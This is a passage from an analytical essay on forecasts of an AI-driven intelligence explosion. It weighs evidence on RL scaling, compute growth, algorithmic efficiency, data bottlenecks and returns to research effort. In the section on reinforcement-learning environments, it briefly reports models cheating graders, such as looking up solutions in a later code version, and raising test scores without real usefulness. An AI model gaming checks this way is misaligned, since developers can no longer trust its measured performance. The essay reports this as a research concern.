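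It is unclear which curve to use outside the tested range. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared Khatri's curve with a straight line against the logarithm of compute, which other groups have used. Both fitted the early part of two training runs on a 14-billion-parameter model almost perfectly. Cheng and colleagues then continued the runs to nearly twice the compute. The run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, but the run on mathematics and programming flattened out on several tests, as Khatri's curve implies. Predictions held up well for mathematics but were less reliable for programming and planning.

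Finding where RL gains plateau is expensive because training has to continue until progress stops. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fits a joint law for pre-training and RL, but the law covers only the part of the curve before the plateau because the runs were too short to locate it. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that no scaling law will hold for arbitrary RL tasks.

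For the largest models, most public evidence comes from a few company charts. Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* uses OpenAI's charts for its reasoning models o1 and o3, although OpenAI had removed the compute figures from the o1 chart. On AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, models typically went from 20 to 80 percent correct with 100 times as much inference compute. Getting the same gain from RL training instead took about 10,000 times as much RL compute.

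Ord then estimated how much more RL compute it would take to match one of the jumps between GPT generations, each of which took about 100 times the pre-training compute. Earlier research suggested that 1,000 times the inference compute gives a similar gain. RL needs twice as many factors of ten as inference, so it would take about a million times the RL compute.

Scaling up RL added little to total training compute at first because RL started from almost nothing. If a company spends 1 percent as much compute on RL as on pre-training, multiplying the RL compute by ten raises the total by only 9 percent. Once the two are equal, as xAI said they were for Grok 4 in July 2025, another tenfold increase in RL compute multiplies the total by 5.5.

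Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that the data behind the RL estimate are thin and that RL has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3. This seems right to me about the exact figures, since a better method can raise the whole curve, as it did for Khatri and colleagues. Ord also wrote when pre-training seemed to have stalled, but OpenAI's 2026 record of its pre-training loss shows gains since then. There is more support for the general pattern, in which each equal gain from RL takes a multiple of the compute needed for the last, than for any particular multiple.

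### What compute alone predicts

According to Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, the compute in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade. Chips became about 1.5 times as cost-effective each year, and spending on them grew about 2.5-fold. Ho and colleagues' central slope turns such growth rates into capability, if methods stay the same:

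| Training compute each year | Capability gained per year | Time horizon after one year | Time for a gain as large as GPT-4 to GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| grows 4-fold, as in the past decade | 0.23 | 2.4 times as long | 4.5 years |
| doubles | 0.12 | 1.5 times as long | 9 years |
| grows 1.5-fold, with flat spending and better chips | 0.07 | 1.3 times as long | 15 years |
| stays the same | 0 | unchanged | never |

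So if compute grows exponentially, the capability score rises steadily and the time horizon doubles at regular intervals. If compute instead rose by a fixed amount each year, each doubling of compute would take longer than the last, and progress would slow.

The frontier has risen by about 0.55 units a year. Ho and colleagues attribute about 0.3 of that to better algorithms, so compute accounts for a little under half of the rise.

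All these forecasts assume the slope stays the same at scales nobody has tested. Genewein and colleagues point out that scaling laws have predicted well over a limited range, but simple ones sometimes break down. The laws also assume enough good text or practice tasks to train on.

In the test case, the stock of chips is fixed, so compute scaling gives no continuing progress. Companies could move chips into training from other uses, but only once. Increasing training's share from a quarter of the chips to all of them would raise capability by 0.23 units and leave no chips to run the AI researchers. Companies could also train for longer on the same chips, but each doubling of compute would take twice as long as the one before.

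The formulas include model size, data and compute, but not research effort. A million AI researchers would therefore leave every prediction in the table unchanged, as long as they did not change the methods.

Researchers changed their training methods even while they were measuring the scaling laws. Chinchilla beat Gopher with the same compute because Hoffmann and colleagues had found a better way to use it. In RL, a small change to the arithmetic raised the ceiling on performance. Such discoveries appear in a scaling law only as new values for its constants, and the law doesn't explain where they came from or how many researchers it took to find them.

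If the number of chips stayed fixed, an intelligence explosion would have to come from AI improving the constants in the scaling laws faster and faster. These laws neither predict that nor rule it out. Predicting it requires a separate equation for research, such as the one Cunningham and colleagues use.

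## Algorithmic progress as a multiplier on compute

Where a scaling law needs new constants for each better training method, the effective-compute theory uses a single number, algorithmic efficiency (*A*). It assumes that capability depends only on effective compute, the product of *A* and training compute *T*:

$$\text{capability} = F(A \times T)$$

*F* can be any increasing function. In this theory, doubling *A* has the same effect as doubling the compute in a training run, so better algorithms can substitute for chips without limit.

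Treating algorithmic progress as a multiplier on compute is a strong assumption, because it means a method that halves the compute needed for a small model must also halve it for the largest one. On a chart of capability against the logarithm of compute, better algorithms would then shift the whole curve left by the same distance without changing its slope.

### Measuring what compute does not explain

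Researchers cannot observe *A* directly, so they estimate it as a remainder. They measure how much capability rose, estimate how much of that rise extra compute would have produced with unchanged methods, and attribute the rest to algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues point out that economists estimate productivity the same way, as the growth in output not explained by growth in labour and capital.

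Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate algorithmic progress using METR's time horizon. They compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and found that the horizon grows roughly as training compute to the power 0.45. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months, or 3.3-fold a year. With that exponent, effective compute must grow about 14-fold a year to produce this growth. If training compute grew fourfold a year, algorithms supplied the remaining factor of 3.5, which matches their central estimate.

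The estimate depends heavily on the exponent. Ho and colleagues' capability score implies 0.62 instead, and the same calculation would then attribute a factor of only 1.7 a year to algorithms. Any error in the estimated effect of compute causes an error in *A*.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known estimate. It uses over 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard bodies of text, and fits a version of the Chinchilla formula in which parameters and data become more productive each year. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, so *A* grew nearly threefold a year and about 22,000-fold over the whole period. Growth in compute still improved performance more than better algorithms did.

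Another way to measure algorithmic progress, without the formula, is to choose a level of capability and track the least compute that any model has needed to reach it. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) does this for models from 2023 to 2025 and estimates that the compute needed falls 16- to 60-fold a year. With so few models, the method can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and matched it with around a fifth of the training compute, which implies progress of 5 to the power 12, or 244 million-fold, a year.

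That example comes from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 review by Anson Ho, who was lead author on the 2024 study. Ho's best guess is that algorithmic progress across all of training, including the stages after pre-training, is tenfold a year.

| Estimate | Growth in *A* per year | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 1.8 to 5.3 | Loss in pre-training, 2012–2023 |
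| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5-fold | 1.9 to 37 | Time horizon, after subtracting compute growth |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold | 2 to 50 | Capability score, after subtracting compute growth |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 2 to 50 | Judgement based on published estimates |
| MIRI | 16- to 60-fold | | Least compute used to reach a given score, 2023–2025 |

The ranges overlap so much that 3-fold and 10-fold a year hardly contradict each other. The estimates also cover different things. The 2024 figure leaves out reinforcement learning and other post-training, where much of the recent progress happened. MIRI measures how quickly followers reduce the compute needed for an existing capability, which can happen much faster than leaders reach new capabilities. For example, a developer can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI mentions DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of its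 teacher's capabilities with 3 percent of the training compute. Counted as a gain in *A*, this is more than thirtyfold, but that gain isn't available at the frontier because the method needs a stronger model to copy.

### What else the remainder contains

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that companies choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how good their algorithms are. For example, a company with excellent algorithms might stay ahead with a modest training run, while a rival makes up for worse algorithms with more data. Comparing the two, extra data seems to achieve very little. A statistical fit will then underestimate the effect of data and attribute some of the progress it produced to the passage of time, which the 2024 formula uses to represent better algorithms.

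There is some sign of this. In experiments that hold the algorithm fixed, the part of the loss that depends on data falls with an exponent of about 0.37, but the 2024 fit gave about 0.04. Taken at face value, the gap means the fit overstated the growth rate of *A* by a factor of nine, so growth of threefold a year would really be about 13 percent a year. Whitfill presents this as a rough first pass, since the two exponents could differ for other reasons. Ho and colleagues had attributed the difference to the scale of the models they studied.

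The bias could also run the other way, if the companies with the best algorithms tend to have the most data. In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of progress of 45 percent a year was estimated as 93 percent under one pattern of choices and 16.5 percent under the other. Anson Ho accepts that the objection may be devastating for the 2024 estimate, but still thinks that progress of several-fold a year is likely, because different methods point to it.

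The remainder also includes the effects of better data, which may account for most of it, and of any training compute that developers do not report. Unreported compute has become a bigger problem since 2024.

It is unclear whether researchers have invented enough to explain a rate of tenfold a year. At that rate, training methods would have become about a million times as efficient in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, yet Epoch AI points out that the two models have broadly similar designs.

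### Algorithms that need scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) argue that most of the measured gain came from a very small number of algorithms whose advantage grows with compute. Much of what looked like steady invention would then have come from growing training budgets, which would undermine the product formula.

They began by testing well-known improvements one at a time. They took a small transformer (the design behind today's language models) with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 1.5. A newer way of encoding each token's position in the text reduced it by a factor of 1.44, and changes to the learning-rate schedule cut it by less than 5 percent.

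The gains also overlapped. The individual gains from four improvements made since 2017 multiply to a factor of 3.55, but the loss from reversing all four at once was only a factor of 1.33. The group compares reversing a single improvement to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car would run worse than a Model T because its other parts don't fit that engine, so the test exaggerates how much the newer engine contributed.

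They then trained models of many sizes, up to 29 million parameters, using three designs: a modern transformer, the same transformer with the four improvements reversed, and an LSTM, the dominant kind of language model before transformers appeared in 2017. They tuned the learning rate separately for each design, subtracted a floor of 1.9 from the loss, and measured how quickly the rest fell as compute rose. The exponent was 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the older version and 0.067 for the LSTM.

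The two transformers improve with compute at nearly the same rate, so the four newer components act like a constant multiplier, as the product formula requires. The LSTM improves more slowly. Its exponent implies that the transformer's advantage grows roughly as the 0.28 power of compute, nearly doubling with each tenfold increase. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a loss of 5.3, and a twenty-ninth to reach 4.4. The fitted curves put the advantage at about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels and 352-fold at 2023 levels.

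The gain from switching from Kaplan's balance of model size and data to Chinchilla's also depends on scale. The two recipes give similar results at the scales Kaplan's group tested but diverge in larger runs. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the switch had raised *A* 3.7-fold by 2023. The smaller improvements raised it another 2.6-fold, which includes an estimate from other studies for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Altogether, *A* rose about 3,360-fold from 2012 to 2023, or 2.1-fold a year, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88 percent of that rise on a logarithmic scale.

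In very small training runs, the improvements they measured total only about 8-fold. Generous allowances for mixture-of-experts, better data and better tokenization raise this to 76-fold, or about 1.5-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues cite the same research for rates of 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. An earlier version, which extrapolated to nearly ten times as much compute, gave a higher frontier figure. Gundlach's follow-up, *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, puts progress at fixed data and model size at about 1.6-fold a year.

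### How far to trust the extrapolation

The final experiments took three days on eight GPUs of a type already several years old. Reaching the budgets of 2023 requires extending the curves by a factor of about 100,000. If the gap between the transformer's and the LSTM's exponents were 25 percent smaller or larger, the 3,360-fold gain would become 485-fold or about 36,000-fold, even if the curves still matched the measured results at one of the smaller scales. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time learning how to scale LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might have closed part of the gap.

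Epoch AI adds that capabilities improved in the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale-dependent algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues did not test data or reinforcement learning.

Even so, the transformer's advantage over LSTMs grows within the range they measured. Other algorithmic improvements seem to follow the same pattern. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the gain from mixture-of-experts keeps rising with compute, to 7-fold or 20-fold at scales where Gundlach's group assumed a constant 2-fold. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) tests newer changes to the transformer whose advantage also increases with scale, reaching 1.55-fold in the largest comparison.

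If the gains from better algorithms depend on training compute, the measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on the baseline algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues show this with a series of mixture-of-experts models, each trained with more compute than the last. The models' efficiency rises 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs, but not at all relative to ordinary transformers, assuming a constant 2-fold gain over them. The 63 percent rise doesn't require anyone to have invented a new algorithm during those years.

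### When software outruns the chips

Cunningham and colleagues think that this research shows conclusively that the product formula is wrong. In an appendix they replace it with an extreme alternative:

$$\text{capability} = \min(A, T) \times T$$

While *A* is smaller than *T*, this is the product formula again. Once *A* exceeds *T*, the algorithms are better than the available compute can exploit, and capability stays at $T^2$ however much further they improve. For example, suppose that training compute stays at 100 units:

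| Algorithmic efficiency *A* | Capability if it equals *A* × *T* | Capability if it equals min(*A*, *T*) × *T* |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 200 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 |

With *A* at 1,000, doubling compute to 200 units would raise capability in the last column from 10,000 to 40,000. The extra compute raises capability both directly and by making it possible to use algorithms that were previously unused.

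The same formula shows how the usual method of estimating *A* can give a wrong answer. Suppose *A* stopped improving at a million, while training compute grows fourfold a year from 100. Capability then rises 16-fold a year. An analyst who divides capability by compute will conclude that algorithms are improving fourfold a year, even though *A* is constant. This error would continue for more than six years, until compute reached a million.

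This formula is at one end of a range, and the product formula is at the other. Nobody claims that AI follows this formula exactly. Even the transformer was useful in small training runs, and a new method could add a constant gain at any scale.

### Predictions for the test case

Under the product formula, capability can keep rising through better software alone. If the number of chips is fixed, *A* has to grow by as much as *A* and *T* together would otherwise have grown. A gain on the capability score as large as the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would take 5.7 years if *A* tripled every year and 2.7 years if it grew tenfold every year. Human-led research achieved these growth rates while its staff and number of chips were growing. If AI systems did the research and made the same advances ten times as fast, the gain would take about seven months at the slower rate and three months at the faster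 one. Whether they could keep speeding up depends on how much research each further improvement in *A* requires.

The disagreement over past rates therefore strongly affects forecasts of an intelligence explosion. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, ran many simulations of a software intelligence explosion with inputs drawn from the published estimates. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest. Learning the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than learning all the other inputs together.

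Under the extreme scale-biased formula, progress in the test case continues until *A* reaches *T* and then stops. If the algorithms already exceed what today's training runs can use, progress stops immediately. A one-time shift of chips into training would bring an unusually large gain, because capability rises with the square of compute.

The measurements suggest something between the two. Using the earlier version of Gundlach's results, Forethought estimates that *A* doubled about every 7 months between 2017 and 2025 for models trained at the frontier, but would have doubled only every 13 months if training compute had stayed fixed at a small scale. Almost all of the progress at that small scale came from the switch to transformers. AI systems doing research on a fixed stock of chips might therefore make many small gains and then wait a long time for the next big one, unless they are much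 better than people at finding it.

Cunningham and colleagues give a good reason why the past may be a poor guide here. Companies were buying more chips every year, so they looked for methods that worked well with more chips and had little reason to look for others. AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have strong reason to look for methods that get more out of small training runs, as university laboratories do now. Economists call this directed technical change. It would let the acceleration continue if enough such methods exist. Anson Ho suspects they are hard to find, since people would otherwise have found them already, but the lack of discoveries so far is weaker evidence if people were mostly looking for other kinds of methods.

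In Forethought's account, the amount of compute available at the start of an intelligence explosion also matters. If each level of compute makes a new set of algorithms worth using, an explosion that began after another large build-out of chips might find many improvements that are not available today. Slow progress at small scale in the past would then be weak evidence of how much progress a fixed but enormous stock of chips would allow. However, researchers would still need to test each idea at close to full scale to see its benefit, and those tests would use the same chips.

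The evidence for scale bias also concerns only training. Reducing the compute needed to run finished models is a separate kind of algorithmic progress, which Gundlach's experiments did not measure. Ord's labour explosion could therefore continue even if models stopped becoming more capable. But to escape the limit, the extra AI researchers would have to find algorithms that make better use of the compute they already have.

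## Data as the limiting input

The effective-compute theory attributes all progress that compute does not explain to algorithms. Beren Millidge, who works in the field, thinks that most of this remainder comes from better training data. If so, AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips might be limited by data rather than chips. The Chinchilla law has a term for data, but it measures only the number of tokens, not what a model can learn from them. According to the data theory, a model becomes good at what its training data shows it how to do, so the supply of suitable data limits how fast progress can go.

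### Millidge's argument

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Millidge splits AI progress into compute, algorithms and data, and finds that few recent algorithmic changes had a large effect. The biggest was reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which depends on good tasks. Others, such as a new optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters), brought much smaller gains.

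Millidge considers the designs of Meta's Llama 2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 practically identical, but their training data differed far more. Llama 2 trained mostly on web pages with little filtering, while Qwen3 trained on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions. Qwen3 performs far better, and closing the gap with more data like Llama 2's would take many times the compute.

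Gains from better data are easy to mistake for gains from compute, because companies improve their data while they scale up. Millidge expects that a model of GPT-4's size, trained on as much data as GPT-4 but of the kind used for GPT-3, would do much worse than GPT-4 on every benchmark. Nobody has released such a model, so outsiders can't measure the difference.

Millidge compares the change to the Flynn effect, the rise in human IQ scores over generations. A child prepared for an exam since birth will outscore an equally able child who has never been to school. But Llama 2 probably still retains more obscure information, such as the content of forum posts from 2008. The comparison also suggests that some of the measured progress is limited to the skills being tested.

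Spending on training data is further evidence. Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell it, each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from AI companies as far as Millidge can tell.

Millidge admits that the case is "theoretically just vibes". For example, Qwen3's training data was both larger and better than Llama 2's, so comparing the two models mixes the effects of data quantity and quality. As a cleaner test, he proposes training old and new model designs on both old and new data with the same compute.

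### Better data or better use of data?

Ho and colleagues seem to have found the opposite in 2024. By their formula, more efficient use of data accounts for 16.8 percent of the improvement between a 2012 model and GPT-3, and more efficient use of parameters accounts for 2.1 percent. Bigger models and more data account for the rest. On their central estimates, the amount of text needed to reach a given level of performance fell by a factor of about 2.5 each year. Cunningham and colleagues cite this as a reason to think that data won't become a bottleneck, since better algorithms keep reducing the amount needed.

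However, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge, the formula can't separate gains from better algorithms from gains from better text. Their result is therefore compatible with Millidge's view. The difference matters because better algorithms would make a fixed supply of text last longer, whereas gains from better text would end when the better text ran out. The split between data and parameters is also statistically weak. Neither yearly gain differs significantly from zero on its own, and Epoch AI mentions that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes attributed most of the gain to parameters.

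A later experiment, *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, comes close to the test Millidge proposed. Published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, it combined seven model recipes with seven text collections, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. The oldest pair was GPT-2's recipe and about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The newest pair was the recipe of OLMo 2, an open model, and a heavily filtered scrape of the whole web. The experiment scored the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

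With the largest training budget, six years of better data cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold (1.51-fold a year), and six years of better recipes cut it 3.7-fold (1.24-fold a year). Changing both cut it about 15-fold (1.57-fold a year). The separate gains would multiply to 44-fold if they were independent, so they must overlap a lot.

Which data is better also depends on the benchmark. Models trained on the Pile, a collection that includes scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code, did worse than models trained on the older Reddit-based collection. The group thinks this is because the benchmarks mostly test knowledge of ordinary English prose.

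The experiment probably overstates the role of data in frontier pre-training. Its largest runs used about a millionth of the compute of frontier models in 2024. Small models have little capacity to waste, so they gain more from careful filtering. Much research on model design has also aimed to keep enormous training runs stable, which does not help small ones. However, the experiment did not include synthetic data or reinforcement learning, where data may matter even more.

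### Where new data could come from

Most of the collections in the experiment were different selections from the same web scrapes, and that source is finite. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens and projects that models will use all of it between 2026 and 2032. A simple calculation gives a similar date. Chinchilla trained on 1.4 trillion tokens in 2022. If compute grows fourfold a year and developers split it evenly between larger models and more text, the text doubles every year and reaches 300 trillion tokens around 2030. Chan and colleagues expect internet data to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028.

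AI can write as much text as its chips allow, but that text is an imperfect substitute for human writing. According to Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), models trained only on synthetic text often do worse than models that also train on some human text. AI may be more useful for choosing among existing texts. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt pointed out to Patel's group that automated researchers could train small models on different selections and see which works best.

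Expert demonstrations are records of skilled people doing a task step by step. OpenAI, for example, has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models for its systems to learn from. People can't demonstrate what they can't do, so demonstrations become less useful as AI surpasses human experts. Forethought expects AI to replace them by thinking about a problem for a long time and then training its successor to reach the same answer quickly. This requires a lot of compute and works only where longer thought produces better answers.

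Models can also generate data by attempting tasks that a computer can check. Developers build reinforcement-learning environments, such as a copy of a travel website or a buggy piece of software, and a grader scores each attempt. Barber and Denain, who gathered information from 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI, found that a task typically costs between $200 and $2,000. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, which would pay for about 500,000 to 5 million tasks at those prices.

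Developers can generate more attempts with more compute, but good tasks are scarce and stop being useful as the model improves. If all attempts at a task fail or all succeed, the model has nothing to compare and learns nothing. Developers therefore want at least 2 or 3 percent of attempts to succeed, and may drop a task once about 70 percent do. A model that improves faster also uses up its tasks faster.

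AI can already write many of these tasks in mathematics. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that AI can produce a large number of problems and keep only those whose answers check out. In other fields, a reliable grader is harder to build. Models find ways to cheat, such as looking up the solution in a later version of the same code. Barber and Denain's interviewees named this cheating as their main concern.

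Mechanize's *Sweatshop data is over* argues that the tacit knowledge of experts is now the bottleneck to AI progress. Mechanize sells training environments, so it has a commercial interest in this claim, but Barber and Denain's interviewees partly support it. They said that experts are fairly easy to find but hard to manage, and that their work is hard to check. AI could do some of that checking, but errors in an AI-built grader would then pass into the models trained on it.

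### AI research and biology

AI research provides an unusual amount of checkable feedback. An AI agent can change a training method, try it on a small model and see within hours or days whether it helped. AI companies can also monitor their own agents and turn each failure into a new practice task.

Chan and colleagues contrast this with biology, where progress may depend on slower, noisier or costlier feedback from the real world. Transformer gives the example of medicines against ageing, which might take 60 years to test. A thousand times as many AI biologists could propose a thousand times as many medicines, but each trial would take just as long because patients would still age at the same rate. Self-driving cars had a similar problem. They have taken decades to develop because safety limits how quickly developers can learn from each version, whereas DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess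 in four hours by playing against itself.

The data theory therefore predicts uneven acceleration. Doubling the number of AI workers could nearly double the useful feedback on tasks where computers check the answers, but might hardly change it on tasks where laboratories or customers check them. The same is true within AI research. Testing whether a piece of code runs faster takes minutes, while testing a new design for the largest models may need a training run of three months or more. Companies also have plenty of code to train on and far fewer records of how good researchers decide what to try.

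*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) draws the stronger conclusion that automating AI research will not quickly produce AI that is superhuman at everything. For most jobs, the internet contains descriptions of the work but no record of anyone doing it. Reed compares learning from these descriptions to learning chess from commentary without seeing the games. Programming is an exception because the text is the work itself.

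Reed doubts that simulations can fill the gap. Some information, such as how customers will react to a product, doesn't exist until somebody tries to sell it. An isolated AI could also raise its test scores without becoming more useful. Reed mentions that human maintainers would have rejected almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted on a well-known programming benchmark.

Forethought replies that learning algorithms transfer between fields much better than trained skills do. A program trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's algorithm learned both games. The transformer, designed for text, also works for images and sound. Automated researchers could therefore look for an algorithm that learns as efficiently as people do, and companies could then gather the little real-world data it needs within a few months. As an example of human efficiency, the publication Transformer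 notes that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours.

Reed answers that researchers can't tell which learning algorithm is best without a varied set of real problems to test it on. The history of the transformer gives both of them some support. The design did transfer to images, but people could find that out only because they had images to test it on. Reed's objection is much stronger against sudden competence in every field than against acceleration in AI research, where the company already has real problems to test on.

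### What the theory predicts in the test case

Suppose first that AI can make all the data it needs. Training runs in the test case no longer grow, so they don't need more text each year, and researchers can reuse the same data across experiments. Better data might even avoid the limit that training compute places on algorithms whose gains depend on scale. Epoch AI raises the possibility that better reinforcement-learning environments alone could drive a software intelligence explosion.

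Making data still uses chips that could do other work. The publication Transformer cites guesses that it already takes about 20 percent of AI companies' compute. Forethought also expects making data to become harder once AI passes the best human experts and can no longer copy them. New research methods would also lack data. Today's models understand the transformer architecture from millions of human-written posts and programs, and nothing similar will exist for a method that an AI has just invented. An AI could perform below human level with its own discoveries until it has generated enough examples to learn them properly.

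Forethought argues that these costs will slow every step by about the same proportion, so that progress still accelerates. Adding delays to Chan and colleagues' example, in which each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the last, shows how much depends on that assumption:

| Delay from making data | First doubling | Tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 months | 0.4 months | 18 months |
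| Every doubling takes 50% longer | 6.8 months | 0.6 months | 26 months |
| None at first, then a factor that grows 40% with each doubling | 4.5 months | 7.9 months | 5 years |

A constant delay postpones the explosion by less than a year. If the delay grows by more than about 32 percent with each doubling, progress slows instead. Forethought expects a constant delay because, it argues, every generation faces the same lack of human examples. That is plausible for new research methods, but less so for graders, which may become harder to build as the work they judge becomes more complex.

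If AI can't make the data it needs, automated researchers would get a burst of progress from choosing better among existing texts, and would then depend on algorithms alone. In the experiment on Patel's website, better recipes alone doubled efficiency a little under half as often as better recipes and data together. AI would therefore have to improve recipes more than twice as fast as people did just to match the past rate. If Ho and colleagues' result mostly reflects algorithms that learn more from the same text, better algorithms could make up for the missing data.

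The evidence best fits an intermediate answer, in which AI can make good data wherever it can easily check the results. Programming, mathematics and much of AI research would speed up first, provided there were enough chips both to generate the data and to run the research. Medicine, management and other fields with slow feedback would improve at the pace of real-world trials, unless the automated researchers found a learning algorithm that needed very few trials.

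## Returns to research effort

Even with plenty of chips and data, automated researchers would find that discoveries get harder once the easy ones have been made, which Thorstad compared to fishing in a pond. In economists' standard model of this difficulty, the pace of discovery depends on how many people are searching and how much they have already found.

### The Jones model

The economist Charles Jones published the model in 1995. It can explain why economic growth stayed roughly constant during the twentieth century while the number of researchers multiplied. For AI software, the formula is:

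$$\dot{A} = \theta R^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

*R* is research effort, for example the number of researchers, and $\theta$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ measures how well researchers work in parallel. If $\lambda$ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. The exponent is probably lower than 1, because researchers duplicate each other's work and some steps have to wait for others. If $\lambda$ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only about 1.5 times as fast.

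The exponent $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate, $\theta R^{\lambda}/A^{\beta}$. If $\beta$ is zero, a team of fixed size can keep increasing *A* at the same percentage rate forever. If $\beta$ is 0.5, that rate halves every time *A* quadruples.

When $\beta$ is positive, steady growth therefore requires more and more research, with $R^{\lambda}$ rising as fast as $A^{\beta}$. In the long run, *A* grows $\lambda/\beta$ times as fast as *R*, a ratio called *r*, the returns to research. If $\lambda$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.5, *r* is 2, and a research staff growing 3 percent a year can support about 6 percent annual growth in *A*.

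*A* doubles *r* times whenever cumulative research doubles, so each doubling of *A* takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much research as the one before. This is exact if $\lambda$ is 1, and it also holds for other values if research effort grows exponentially.

### When AI does the research

In the test case, more efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, so *R* rises in proportion to *A*. Putting *A* in place of *R* gives:

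$$\dot{A} = kA^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

This equation produces the three regimes of growth, and its total elasticity is $1+\lambda-\beta$. Progress accelerates if the total is above 1, meaning $\lambda > \beta$ and therefore $r > 1$. Each doubling takes $2^{\lambda(1/r-1)}$ times as long as the last.

The table shows the results for $\lambda = 1$:

| *r* | Research needed for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Pace after *A* has risen a million-fold |
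|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.38 times | 1.19 times | 1/32 of the starting pace |
| 1 | 2 times | the same | the same |
| 1.2 | 1.78 times | 0.89 times | 10 times as fast |
| 2 | 1.41 times | 0.71 times | 1,000 times as fast |

At an *r* of 1.2, progress accelerates gradually. A million-fold gain is 20 doublings, which together take about eight times as long as the first. By the end, progress is about ten times as fast. This takes about four years if the first doubling takes six months, and about eight months if it takes one month.

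For a given *r*, a lower $\lambda$ makes successive doublings speed up less if *r* is above the threshold and slow down less if it is below, but it does not move the threshold. With $\lambda$ at 0.6, each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the last if *r* is 1.2, and 1.11 times as long if *r* is 0.8.

Software progress can be fast even while it is slowing down. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson consider a case where *r* is 0.7, the first doubling of software takes a month, and the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software still improves about 30-fold in less than a year. They think this is roughly how fast the best AI systems were improving when they wrote, including the gains from growing hardware.

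### Estimates of *r*

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Jones and two co-authors, provides the best-known estimates. It puts $\beta$ at about 3.1 for the US economy as a whole, assuming that $\lambda$ is 1, which makes *r* about 0.32. Between 1948 and 2014, productivity grew by 1.41 percent a year while research effort grew by 5.15 percent. If AI software had the same $\lambda$ and $\beta$, each doubling in the test case would take more than four times as long as the last.

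Computer chips are at the other extreme. Thorstad cites an eighteenfold rise in effort over about 21 doublings of performance, which implies an *r* of about 5. Eth and Davidson give about 7 for computing hardware in general and about 5 for graphics chips, and warn that both may be somewhat too high. Because *r* varies so much between fields, evidence about AI has to come from AI itself or a closely related field.

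The best software data in *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) are for Stockfish, a free chess program. The paper uses 255 measurements of Stockfish's efficiency between 2013 and 2024, and measures research effort by the number of tests its developers ran each day. The resulting estimate of *r* is 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could be slightly above 1.

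A quicker way to estimate *r* is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort. For Stockfish, dividing 55 percent a year by 23 percent gives 2.4, almost three times the careful estimate. The shortcut works when both have been growing exponentially for a long time. Otherwise it wrongly attributes some progress to growth in effort, when steady effort would have produced that progress anyway. For a team that never grew but still improved its program, the shortcut would give an infinite *r*.

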